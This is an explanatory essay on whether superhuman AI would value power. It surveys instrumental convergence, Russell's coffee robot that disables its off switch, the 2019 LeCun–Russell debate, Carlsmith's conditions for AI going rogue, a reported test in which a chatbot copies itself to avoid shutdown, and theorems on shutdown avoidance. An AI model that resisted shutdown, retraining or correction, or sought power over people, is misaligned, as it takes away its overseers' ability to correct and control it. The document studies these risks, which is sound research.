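# Would artificial minds that surpass humans value power over themselves and others, and what would follow for alignment?

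## What it means for an artificial mind to value power

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the aims their makers intend. One of its central questions is whether systems more capable than people would want power. A capable system that wanted to keep its power would be dangerous in an unusual way, because it would try to evade people's efforts to stop it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) compares this danger with a nuclear meltdown, which leaves contamination that is hard to clean up but doesn't try to escape the cleaners.

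Opinions differ widely on how likely this is. In April 2021 Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI destroys humanity's long-term prospects by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent. The three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award also disagree. Yann LeCun has called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it seriously. The philosopher Adam Bales, who describes their disagreement in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, but he thinks the possibility is worth working through. That is difficult because "power" has several meanings.

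Suppose a drug company gives an AI agent the job of finding a new antibiotic. The agent could want more computing power to test more molecules, which would give it *power to act*. It could want the company not to retrain it to behave differently, which would give it *power over itself*. It could also want to direct the laboratory staff, which would give it *power over others*. An agent might want the computing power very much and be indifferent to the rest.

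### Power to act, power over others and power over itself

Power to act, which philosophers usually call "power-to", is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued for this sense from the history of the word, which is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, both meaning "to be able". She described power as "capacity, potential, ability, or wherewithal" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, 2005). Peter Morriss, another theorist, treats it as a disposition, which its owner has whether or not they ever use it, just as a company with money in the bank has power to act even on a day when it buys nothing.

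Power over others, or "power-over", is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. The definition comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who explained it in *The Concept of Power* with two scenes in a street. A man on the corner "commands" all drivers to keep to the right, and they do, but they would have done so anyway, so he has no power over them. A policeman who turns the traffic left when most of it would have gone straight ahead does have power over the drivers. Dahl then gave the idea a number. Let *w* be something A does and *x* something B might do in response. The amount of A's power is

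M = P(x | A does w) − P(x | A does not do w),

the difference A's action makes to the probability of B's response. A professor who threatens to fail a student unless he reads a certain book over the holidays, and so raises the chance of his reading it from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100, has power of 0.98 over him in that matter. If the laboratory staff would run some experiment one time in ten unprompted and nine times in ten on the AI agent's instruction, the agent's power over them is 0.8. Dahl confined his definition to relations among people, so this extends it, but the arithmetic works the same for a machine. It also takes no account of intent: an agent could have a large effect on what people do without aiming at any.

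Dahl's measure does not imply that such power is wrong. In *Rethinking Power* (1998), the philosopher Amy Allen criticised feminist theories for focusing too narrowly on either domination or empowerment. She gave the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and who fills which position, but does so with their consent, to sharpen their skills and further their careers. As Bales remarks, it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers the team.

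*Domination* is illegitimate power over others, and according to the political philosopher Philip Pettit, someone can dominate people without interfering with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of slaves whose well-meaning master leaves them alone. They are better off than a cruel master's slaves, but they are not free, because the law lets their master start whipping them whenever he likes. People are free, in Pettit's view, when no one has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". By this standard, an AI system that ran a country's army and economy, and that nobody could overrule, would dominate the inhabitants even if it never gave them an order.

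Bales speaks of *illegitimate* power, while Pettit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, means *uncontrolled* power. Whether power is uncontrolled depends on who can check whom, not on a moral judgment. The difference is small for most purposes, since Bales suggests that power may be illegitimate when its holder need not respond to the interests of the people under it. In Pettit's example of controlled power, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however hard she pleads. Bob has power over Andrea, but he answers to her for how he uses it. An AI agent that assigned laboratory work under rules the staff could revoke would be in Bob's position.

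An agent has power over itself to the extent that it, rather than its makers, controls whether it runs, what goals it has, and how it is copied or changed. Political philosophy has two similar ideas. One is self-mastery. In this sense, a gambling addict who wishes he did not want to gamble is free only when he acts on that wish. The other is Pettit's idea of independence from a master, which is closer to the issue with machines because the drug company's agent could have perfect command of its own impulses and the company could still retrain it at any moment. By Dahl's measure, a company that can retrain its agent at will has a great deal of power over it. An agent that blocked the retraining would take that power away from the company without necessarily gaining any ability to direct people, though it would gain that ability too if it blocked the retraining by deceiving or threatening the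 engineers.

Writers on AI risk often don't specify what kind of power they mean. Bales adopts Carlsmith's definition of power as whatever proves useful, in a particular environment, to many kinds of agent with many kinds of objective. Examples include money, computing power and technologies with many uses. The definition doesn't refer to other people, so it would fit even an agent alone on an empty planet, and Bales points out that it therefore describes power to act. Thomas Hobbes similarly defined a person's power, in the seventeenth century, as their present means to some future apparent good. But Carlsmith goes on to examine the danger that AI systems will seek power *over humans*. An argument from his definition to that danger must also show why an agent that wants to be able to do things would end up controlling people.

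Philosophers disagree about how distinct power over others is from power to act. Allen and Steven Lukes regard power over others as one variety of power to act, the capacity to impose one's will on someone, while Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg hold that the two are different concepts. Pamela Pansardi, in *Power to and power over* (2012), argues that both describe the same social facts and are two aspects of a single concept. Morriss, in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, replies that she has shown something about how much people depend on one another but nothing about the concept of power, which remains that of an ability. The dispute matters little for predictions about machines, because even if power over others is a variety of power to act, an agent can want power to act without wanting power over others.

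### Agents and their goals

An *agent* is a system that chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve its goals. In Carlsmith's practical test, a system plans as an agent if what it does is close enough to using a model of the world to pick actions with good results that thinking of it this way predicts its behaviour. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, passes this test, but a thermostat and a ball rolling downhill do not. A text generator that writes an excellent business plan on request also fails unless it writes the plan to promote some objective of its own. A system can pass without planning all the time or having simple goals. The test can be hard to apply, though. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, carries out complex strategies over long stretches of play, and Carlsmith leaves open whether it does anything close enough to weighing the long-term consequences of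 its moves.

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. If the drug company's agent has the final goal of finding an antibiotic, getting more computers can be an instrumental goal.

Whether they are depends on what they cost and how much they help, and the usual way to work this out is by *expected utility*. Give each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how good it is by the agent's lights. Multiply each by the probability that the outcome follows from a given action and add up the results:

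EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome).

Suppose an agent values a new antibiotic at 100 if it succeeds today, 90 if it succeeds after a delay, and 0 if it fails. With its present computers the agent has a 30 percent chance of success, so carrying on has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 = 30. Getting more computers first causes the delay but raises the chance to 50 percent, which gives 0.5 × 90 = 45, so an agent that maximises expected utility seeks the computers. If they raised the chance only to 32 percent, the expected utility would be 28.8 and the agent would carry on with those it has. Real systems may fit this model badly. Carlsmith avoids relying on it and requires only that planners pursue objectives in a recognisable way.

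### Wanting power as a means, as an end, or as part of having goals

The agent in this example values power *as a means*. It wants computers only for the antibiotic and would trade all of them for a finished antibiotic. Most of the case for expecting AI systems to seek power rests on the claim that power is useful for almost any goal.

An agent could also value power as an end in itself, in which case it might refuse the exchange. Carlsmith grants that AI systems might come to want power in this way but leaves the possibility aside. People who want power for its own sake often want it over other people, but an agent could have the first desire without the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hannah Arendt thought of power as an end in itself, but by power she meant the human ability to act in concert, which she distinguished sharply from force and violence.

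The remaining possibility is that valuing power is part of having goals at all. Pursuing an outcome, rather than merely hoping for it, means trying to bring it about, and it is hard to see how anything could try to do that while being wholly indifferent to whether it could. If that is right, a system with no concern for its own power to act would not be an agent. This argument has some force, but it covers only power to act, and only as much of it as the goal requires. The concern also may not have to be for the agent's own power, since an agent that cared only that an antibiotic existed would hand its computers to a better researcher.

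An artificial mind "values" something, in any of these senses, if it consistently gives up other things to get or keep it across many situations. These choices need not involve feeling or consciousness. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) therefore objects to calling such tendencies "drives", because the word suggests a felt urge. Most adults file a tax return every year to stay out of trouble, and nobody supposes that they have a drive to do it. A single episode proves little, since an agent that resisted retraining once might have misread an instruction. If it resisted whenever retraining threatened its project and cooperated otherwise, that would show that it valued the project and resisted in order to protect it.

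Some philosophers think having goals requires more than this. They hold that a thing must "give a damn", in John Haugeland's phrase, and that this takes a body and a place in a social world. On this view, a machine that lacked these would have no goals and so could not value power. Bales thinks the argument should shift people's views somewhat but not settle the matter. He replies that engineers might one day build systems that do give a damn, and that systems that don't might still choose actions to promote some result, which is enough to raise the worry about power. This reply seems right about behaviour. The objection would be stronger if systems that care about nothing could not pursue an aim for long, which testing could show.

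Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system could have that skill in the highest degree and use it to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. It could also be intelligent in this sense while lacking wisdom or moral insight, or while being irrational in some richer sense. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which minds engineers will build or how easily they could build one with a chosen goal. Some philosophers dispute it, including followers of Immanuel Kant who, as Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* explains, expect the desires of rational beings to converge. If the thesis holds, nobody can infer from a machine's intelligence alone that it will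 want power for its own sake, or that it won't. Human ambition isn't much of a guide either. Bostrom notes that a social species might evolve a concern with competition and reputation, whereas an artificial mind need not care about either unless, say, its makers copied it from a human brain.

### What "surpassing humans" means

Carlsmith calls a system more intelligent than humans if it is better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. Systems can have these abilities in different proportions, but we can still compare them overall, just as a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack even though houses differ in many respects. Bostrom reserves the word *superintelligence* for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Carlsmith sets a lower bar because a system might be dangerous well before that point.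 He requires only that a system outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.

Evidence from existing AI systems does not settle whether artificial minds that surpass humans would value power. AI systems already outperform people at particular tasks, and what they choose when offered power is evidence about machines that people train and deploy in similar ways. But a system may decline power because it does not want it, because it cannot yet see how it could use it, or because it expects the attempt to fail. A more capable system would be better at seeing the uses of power and at getting it, so it could behave differently even with the same final goal.

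## Power as a means to almost any goal

The usual argument for expecting AI systems to seek power begins with goals that have nothing to do with power. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). He illustrated it with a chess-playing robot in a 2008 talk on the paper, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). The robot can't play if it is turned off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off. It would also play better with more computing power, so it has a reason to acquire some, no matter who owns it.

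### The argument and the goals it predicts

The reasoning has four steps:

1. An agent has some final goal.
2. Certain things, such as staying in operation and having more resources, would make the agent more likely to achieve the goal, and would do the same for agents with very different goals.
3. If the agent is capable enough, it works this out.
4. The agent therefore pursues those things, unless something else it cares about outweighs the benefit.

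Bostrom used the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that some instrumental goals serve a very wide range of final goals. He added that these goals must also help in a wide range of situations, and that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise them.

Omohundro thought that powerful systems would come to maximise expected utility because, according to a theorem in economics, an agent that does not behave as if it maximises expected utility can lose resources and get nothing in return. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it will keep paying to travel in a circle. He expected a system that could inspect and change itself to remove such faults. Bostrom doubts that systems would always have reason to do this. An agent with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities would lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it never expects to meet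 one, it may do better to save the effort of correcting its beliefs.

What an agent would do to gain or keep power depends heavily on what else it cares about. Omohundro called the predicted tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the chess robot kills an engineer who keeps trying to unplug it, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. If murder counted heavily against its goals, the robot would look for another way to keep playing or let the engineer unplug it.

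Omohundro and Bostrom divide up the list of instrumental goals differently, but between them they name six.

| Instrumental goal | Why a chess robot might want it | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | It plays no games once someone unplugs it | Over itself |
| Keeping its final goal | It would play less chess if someone made it value checkers too | Over itself |
| Becoming more intelligent | It would choose better moves | To act |
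| Better technology and more efficient methods | It could examine more moves on the same hardware | To act |
| More resources | It could pay for processors, chess books and tutors | To act |
| Removing threats | Nobody could then unplug it | Over others, if the threats are people |

Some goals involve more than one kind of power. A robot that rewrote its own program against its makers' orders would gain power over itself as well as power to act. But most of the list concerns what the agent can do and whether it can keep doing it. Power over others matters when people stand in the agent's way or own something useful. Omohundro wrote that if others have resources, systems will want to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", so domination is only one of five methods, which also include trade. Bostrom mentions the removal of threats only in his conclusion, where he writes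 that people might be threats and are certainly made of usable matter.

Bostrom also notes that several of these goals are not always worth pursuing. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. New technology takes work to develop and to learn, and an agent that can't use extra raw materials may not find them worth collecting. If rivals of similar strength have already taken everything within reach, a latecomer may have no chance to expand.

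He thinks the problem remains even when an agent's goals are modest. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check its count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent will keep checking if using extra resources has no downside and it has no better use for them. Similarly, an agent that cared only about its home planet could use material from the rest of the universe to build defences around that planet.

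Bostrom thinks an agent's cooperation does not guarantee safety if it cooperates only because doing so serves its goal. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might serve people well as long as they supply its computers. If it later expected to calculate more digits without people's help, its behaviour would change at once, although its final goal would be the same.

### Fetching the coffee

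The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to bring someone coffee. The robot has a reason to preserve itself because "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and failing is worth 0. There is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. It could instead disable the switch at a cost *c*, after which it would be certain to deliver the coffee, and the expected utility of doing that is 1 − *c*. The robot disables the switch only if

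1 − *c* > 0.9, that is, if *c* < 0.1.

The robot disables its off switch if the penalty for doing so is small enough, even though it doesn't fear death or want to control anyone. In Russell's own version, the robot has a button that switches off the *human*, and there is no penalty for pressing it. Any chance of interruption then makes pressing the button part of the best plan.

If *c* is 0.05, perhaps because disabling the switch takes a minute and the coffee cools, the robot disables it. If *c* is 0.2, it doesn't. The value of *c* could reflect wasted time, the risk that people notice and punish the robot, or a penalty that its designers built into its goals. Now suppose the robot could ask its owner to wait until the coffee arrives, and asking cut the chance of a shutdown from 10 percent to 2 percent. Cooperating would then be worth 0.98, so the robot would disable the switch only if *c*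 were less than 0.02, even though it wants the coffee as much as before.

### The debate of 2019

In September 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that a machine would have no reason to want to take over the world. They wrote that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do", and that people expect intelligent machines to seek dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate one another. They added that animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through.

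LeCun and Zador supported this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. They concluded that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

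This is a good argument against assuming that a machine would enjoy ruling people, but it doesn't apply to the coffee robot, which never had such an urge. Russell replied this way when LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. He described the version with the button and called the result "a simple mathematical observation".

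LeCun answered that he understood the argument but thought it would matter only in a world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them bad objectives without safeguards. He made five points:

- The robot's interest in self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee.
- Only very stupid designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards in it.
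- Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when the machine misbehaved.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
- A second machine, specialised in stopping the first, would win if it had similar computing resources.

Zador questioned whether switching off the human would be the best plan. If the robot isn't all-powerful, attacking people is risky, because they will retaliate. An all-powerful robot would have endless other ways to protect itself, such as a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. A forcefield would hurt no one, but it would prevent people from stopping the robot if it did something else they objected to.

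LeCun compared safeguards to the brakes on a car. A car without brakes would kill people, but nobody builds one. The coffee example partly supports him. If the designers penalize the robot 0.2 for disabling its switch, it leaves the switch alone. But if the chance of a shutdown rises to 30 percent, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.7 and disabling it is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the robot disables it. The safeguard has to be strong enough for situations the designers did not foresee and cover every harmful method the robot might find. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such exceptions to write each one into an objective.

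LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped selecting content to maximise clicks. Russell took this as proof that capable people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system. LeCun thought it unremarkable, since the company had noticed the bad effects and corrected them, as societies do with their laws. The episode is good evidence that people make such mistakes. But Facebook's software had no way to resist the correction, so this is only weak evidence that people could correct a mistake in an agent with a reason to protect its goal.

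By the end, LeCun and Russell agreed on more than their tone suggested. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict all the effects of an objective, so designers must be able to change it. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine with a badly designed objective that could not be modified and enough power to threaten humanity. Summing up, Yoshua Bengio thought the main question was whether people can solve the problem of machines whose values differ from theirs. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, but that Russell was not, because the remaining risk was to everyone's existence.

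Alex Turner, who was then trying to prove theorems about power-seeking, later criticised the debaters for arguing before they had settled what the question was. Russell and Zador could both be right, because Russell had shown that disabling the human is the best plan in one task he designed, while Zador had claimed that killing all humans is the best strategy in almost no scenarios. Turner said they should have chosen a fixed environment to represent the real world and asked how likely it is, given the goals an agent might have, that seeking power is its best plan or that it learns to seek power.

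Turner also criticised LeCun's argument that instrumental goals must be much weaker than built-in ones, because otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate too. In Turner's view, orangutans show that some fairly intelligent minds do not put power first. They don't show why, and engineers may not find it easy to build a machine that resembles them in this respect.

### When the incentive is strong enough

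In a later essay, Carlsmith similarly writes that discussions of instrumental convergence, including his own earlier work, are often too vague because they show only that an agent has *some* incentive to seek power. He sets out three groups of conditions for an AI system to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful ways that its makers did not intend.

*Agency.* The system must be an agent that sticks to its plans long enough to carry them out, and its planning must include the option of going rogue. Many programs don't meet these conditions. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects to Omohundro that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its makers defined, so the program could never consider protecting its power supply. That is right about ordinary chess programs, but an agent that runs experiments or manages a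 business has to plan for the outside world. In 2019 LeCun could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents already meet many of his conditions, and that companies are aiming for the rest because they want systems that can do a good employee's work.

A system has reason to seek power as a means only if it cares at least a little about the results of its actions, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. If it has ten minutes to finish a piece of code, breaking into other computers for extra processing power may take too long to be worthwhile. LeCun similarly argues that a robot sent to fetch coffee loses interest in survival after the delivery. Many useful tasks are short, but Carlsmith notes that some, such as helping a company grow over five years, are not.

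*Incentives.* Going rogue must look better to the system, all things considered, than the best cooperative option it has. Carlsmith describes this comparison in words, but it can be written as

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *N*.

Here *p* is the probability that the attempt succeeds. *S* is how much the agent values success, minus how much it dislikes what it must do to succeed. *F* is the value to the agent of trying and failing, and *N* is the value of its best cooperative option.

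Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false name. Suppose she values that life at 75, after subtracting her dislike of lying and stealing, and values getting caught at 0. Stealing then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 75 = 37.5. She stays honest if she likes her job and values keeping it at 70, but steals if she hates it and values keeping it at 30, even though the money, the odds and her scruples are the same in both cases.

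The same comparison helps with a test that Geoffrey Hinton has cited as a sign that chatbots want to survive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email explaining that it faced shutdown because the company had dropped that goal, and describing how it might copy itself to a new server. Accepting shutdown would have done almost nothing for the chatbot's assigned goal, and the researchers had told it to ignore any scruples and shown it how to copy itself. Copying itself in those conditions would fit the argument for instrumental convergence, but would be little evidence of what the same system would do with an ordinary job and other things to care about.

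A good cooperative option protects people less as the agent's chance of successfully taking power rises. If the employee were 95 percent sure of getting away with the theft, stealing would be worth 0.95 × 75 = 71.25, and she would steal even from the job she likes. Carlsmith thinks that much of the classic writing on AI risk assumes an extreme case, in which a superintelligent agent could take over the world easily and by many different routes. Such an agent hardly needs to consider failure and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it objects to doing, so even a slight preference for having taken over would be enough to make it try. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent would be in that position, especially if AI capabilities improved very quickly. He also thinks this is far from certain, because many slightly weaker AI systems would already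 exist and people could use them to guard against it.

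## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

Turner complained that nobody in the 2019 debate had fixed an environment and asked how many goals would make power worth seeking in it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many simple environments most goals do. Other researchers have since extended the result to agents that act less than optimally. The main dispute now is whether a fact about most *possible* goals is any guide to the goals that real AI systems will have.

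### A formula for power

Turner and colleagues worked with *Markov decision processes*, a standard model of decisions made one step at a time. The world is in one of a fixed set of states. At each step the agent picks an action, and the action and the current state determine how likely each next state is. A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is to be there, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount rate γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 times as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away for 0.81 times as much, so a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an *optimal* policy collects the most reward possible.

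The reward function plays the part of a final goal. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by asking how well an agent could do from a given state under many different reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, R) − R(s)].

Here s is the state, R is a reward function, and V(s, R) is the total discounted reward that the best policy for R collects starting from s. E is the average over all the reward functions being considered. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front converts the total over an endless future into roughly a reward per step. Without it, the result would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

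Suppose an agent must choose between door A, which opens on a corridor to one room, and door B, which opens on a corridor to three rooms. Behind door B, the agent can choose which room to enter. It stays for good in whichever room it enters. Each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Behind door A the agent gets the only room's reward, which averages 0.5. Behind door B it takes the highest of three rewards, which averages 0.75, since the highest of *n* such draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1). In this case the formula gives exactly those averages, so the first corridor has a POWER of 0.5 and the second has 0.75.

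The corridors' own rewards hardly matter to a patient agent choosing a door, since it will spend forever in a room, so we can ignore them. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three are behind door B, so door B is the better choice in three quarters of draws. In the remaining quarter, the agent does best by choosing the door that gives it less power.

How long the agent can stay in a state also affects its POWER. In one example from Turner and colleagues, the agent can remain in one state indefinitely but can visit a second only on alternate steps. With γ at 0.9, its POWER is about 0.59. It would be 0.67 if the agent could remain in either state, and 0.5 if only one state were available.

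### Why most goals favour more options

These figures depend on the uniform draw. If we considered only reward functions that reward the room behind door A, the corridor leading to it would have more POWER than the other corridor. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that would hold for any starting rewards, and they got it by rearranging the rewards.

An agent that values the room behind door A at 10 and the three rooms behind door B at 5, 3 and 0 chooses door A. But there are 24 ways to distribute those four numbers among the four rooms. The 10 is behind door A in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the agent chooses door B. The split is the same for any four different numbers. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the action as favour the alternative.

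The proof requires a symmetry in the environment. The options behind door B must contain a copy of the options behind door A, meaning that swapping the names of some states would turn everything the agent can do behind A into something it can do behind B. If the corridor behind door B had a trapdoor that caught the agent one time in ten, there would be no exact copy and the theorem would not apply, even though door B might still be better for most goals.

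Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have exactly this symmetry. The requirement is easier to meet if the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future, because then it matters only where the agent can end up, not how it gets there. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could settle in any of several other states, most reward functions make one of those the best, so an optimal agent tends to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, a player about to walk into a ghost can reach one "game over" state by continuing and thousands of other long-run patterns of play by turning round.

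Even so, seeking POWER can be a mistake for most goals. POWER is an average, and a few large gains can raise an average while most cases get worse. Suppose that a detour to a more powerful position gains 10 points for each of three reward functions and loses 1 point for each of seven others. The detour leads to more POWER, but agents with seven of the ten reward functions should skip it. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where seeking POWER is a mistake for most goals in this way.

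POWER measures an agent's power to act, and an agent that prevents its own shutdown also gains some power over itself. The theorems do not cover power over others, because the model treats any other people as part of the environment. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they write that they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER would disempower anyone.

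### From perfect agents to trained ones

Real AI systems rarely find the best possible policy, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The settings can be a reward function or anything else that affects the choice. Suppose each setting that leads to outcome A can be rearranged into *n* settings that lead to outcomes in group B, with no overlaps. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to B as to A.

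Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that has three endings: the ghost catches the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. If the player values these at 10, 5 and 0, it walks into the ghost. Of the six ways to assign these values to the endings, two make the player die and four make it survive. The player doesn't have to be rational. For example, a player that reads a number from one to six and walks into the ghost only on a one survives under five of the six settings. The theorem would not cover a player that walked into the ghost under every setting, because that player would not be retargetable.

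The theorem's prediction depends on what the settings attach values to. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose the player will die unless it takes the ladder. If its settings attach values to actions, at least four settings favour some other action for every one that favours the ladder, so the player usually dies. If they attach values to what the player will see much later in the game, most settings favour the ladder, because a player that stays alive can see far more of the game. The same theorem applies in both cases, but it predicts survival only for a player that chooses by long-term outcomes.

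Turner and Tadepalli speculate, based on the same game, that better training methods would make power-seeking more common. DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so it stays there whatever the reward. An algorithm that explores further might stay in the first room if it got more reward for the key there than for a sword in another room. If the designers swapped the two rewards, it would leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli think real-world agents in 2022 could not learn anything as complicated as resisting shutdown, and that this, rather than a lack of incentive, explains why the agents did not resist it.

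However, the settings in this argument are the rewards that designers use in training, and the trained system may end up wanting something else. Turner and Tadepalli mention this difficulty. Training changes a system in ways that earned reward in the past, but the system may not pursue reward in new circumstances.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to address this by asking which goals a system could have after training. Their example is the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent that played well might have learned the goal of getting the coin or the goal of reaching the end, because both lead to the same behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar call the set of all goals for which an agent's behaviour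 in training is optimal its *training-compatible goal set*.

The agent might later face a situation that never came up in training, where it can either shut down or carry on. Training gave it no rewards for the states that might follow, so a training-compatible goal can assign them any rewards. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state that the agent could return to repeatedly produces a goal that fits the training just as well but favours carrying on. If there are *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. That is 90 percent for 9 states and 99 percent for 99.

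In this model the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, while it can collect other rewards repeatedly. With γ at 0.9, a state that the agent can occupy at every step is worth ten times its reward, so shutdown is better only if its reward is more than ten times as large. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. This excludes an agent that would prefer to shut down because every further step brings a negative reward.

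Two of their other assumptions are harder to accept. One is that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the compatible set. The other is that the new situation leads to no state the agent met in training. Together these imply that what the agent learned about old situations has no influence on how it values new ones. Real systems do generalize from their training. A system that has learned to stop when asked in a thousand different settings will probably stop in the next one too, although the goal "stop in these thousand settings and never again" fits its training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar describe both as simplifying assumptions and ask for work on how likely they are to hold.

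### Tarsney's version

The philosopher Christian Tarsney wanted a result that relied less on the details of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Turner's theorems require rewards that add up over time, and an earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares requires a world divided into separate regions containing resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision trees instead. At some points in a tree the agent makes a choice, at others chance determines what happens next, and every path ends in a final outcome. Each plan the agent could follow gives it a *lottery*, meaning a probability for each outcome. The agent has more power at a position in the tree if a wider range of lotteries is available there.

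Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals with a randomly drawn utility function. He assumes only that the draw doesn't favour some outcomes over others in advance, gives every range of utilities some chance, and has no chance of producing an agent that values all outcomes equally. He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence for a random agent choosing between two positions. Power is a *weakly* convergent goal if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it is practically certain to.

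Whether power is convergent in each sense depends on what counts as a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney tries four definitions.

| When position X gives more power than position Y | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | Is more likely to choose X |
| X extends Y's lotteries in every direction | Almost certainly chooses X |
| X would offer all of Y's lotteries and more if some outcomes swapped names | Is at least as likely to choose X |
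| X would extend Y's lotteries in every direction if some outcomes swapped names | Is more likely to choose X |

Survival usually fits the first definition, because a surviving agent can still do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, and it normally has many other options. Free information fits it in the weaker sense that it never removes an option, since the agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power come close to the second definition to the extent that they make an agent better at whatever it tries to do. An agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to gain power of the second kind. It might accept no risk for power of the first kind, because it may not want any of the extra lotteries.

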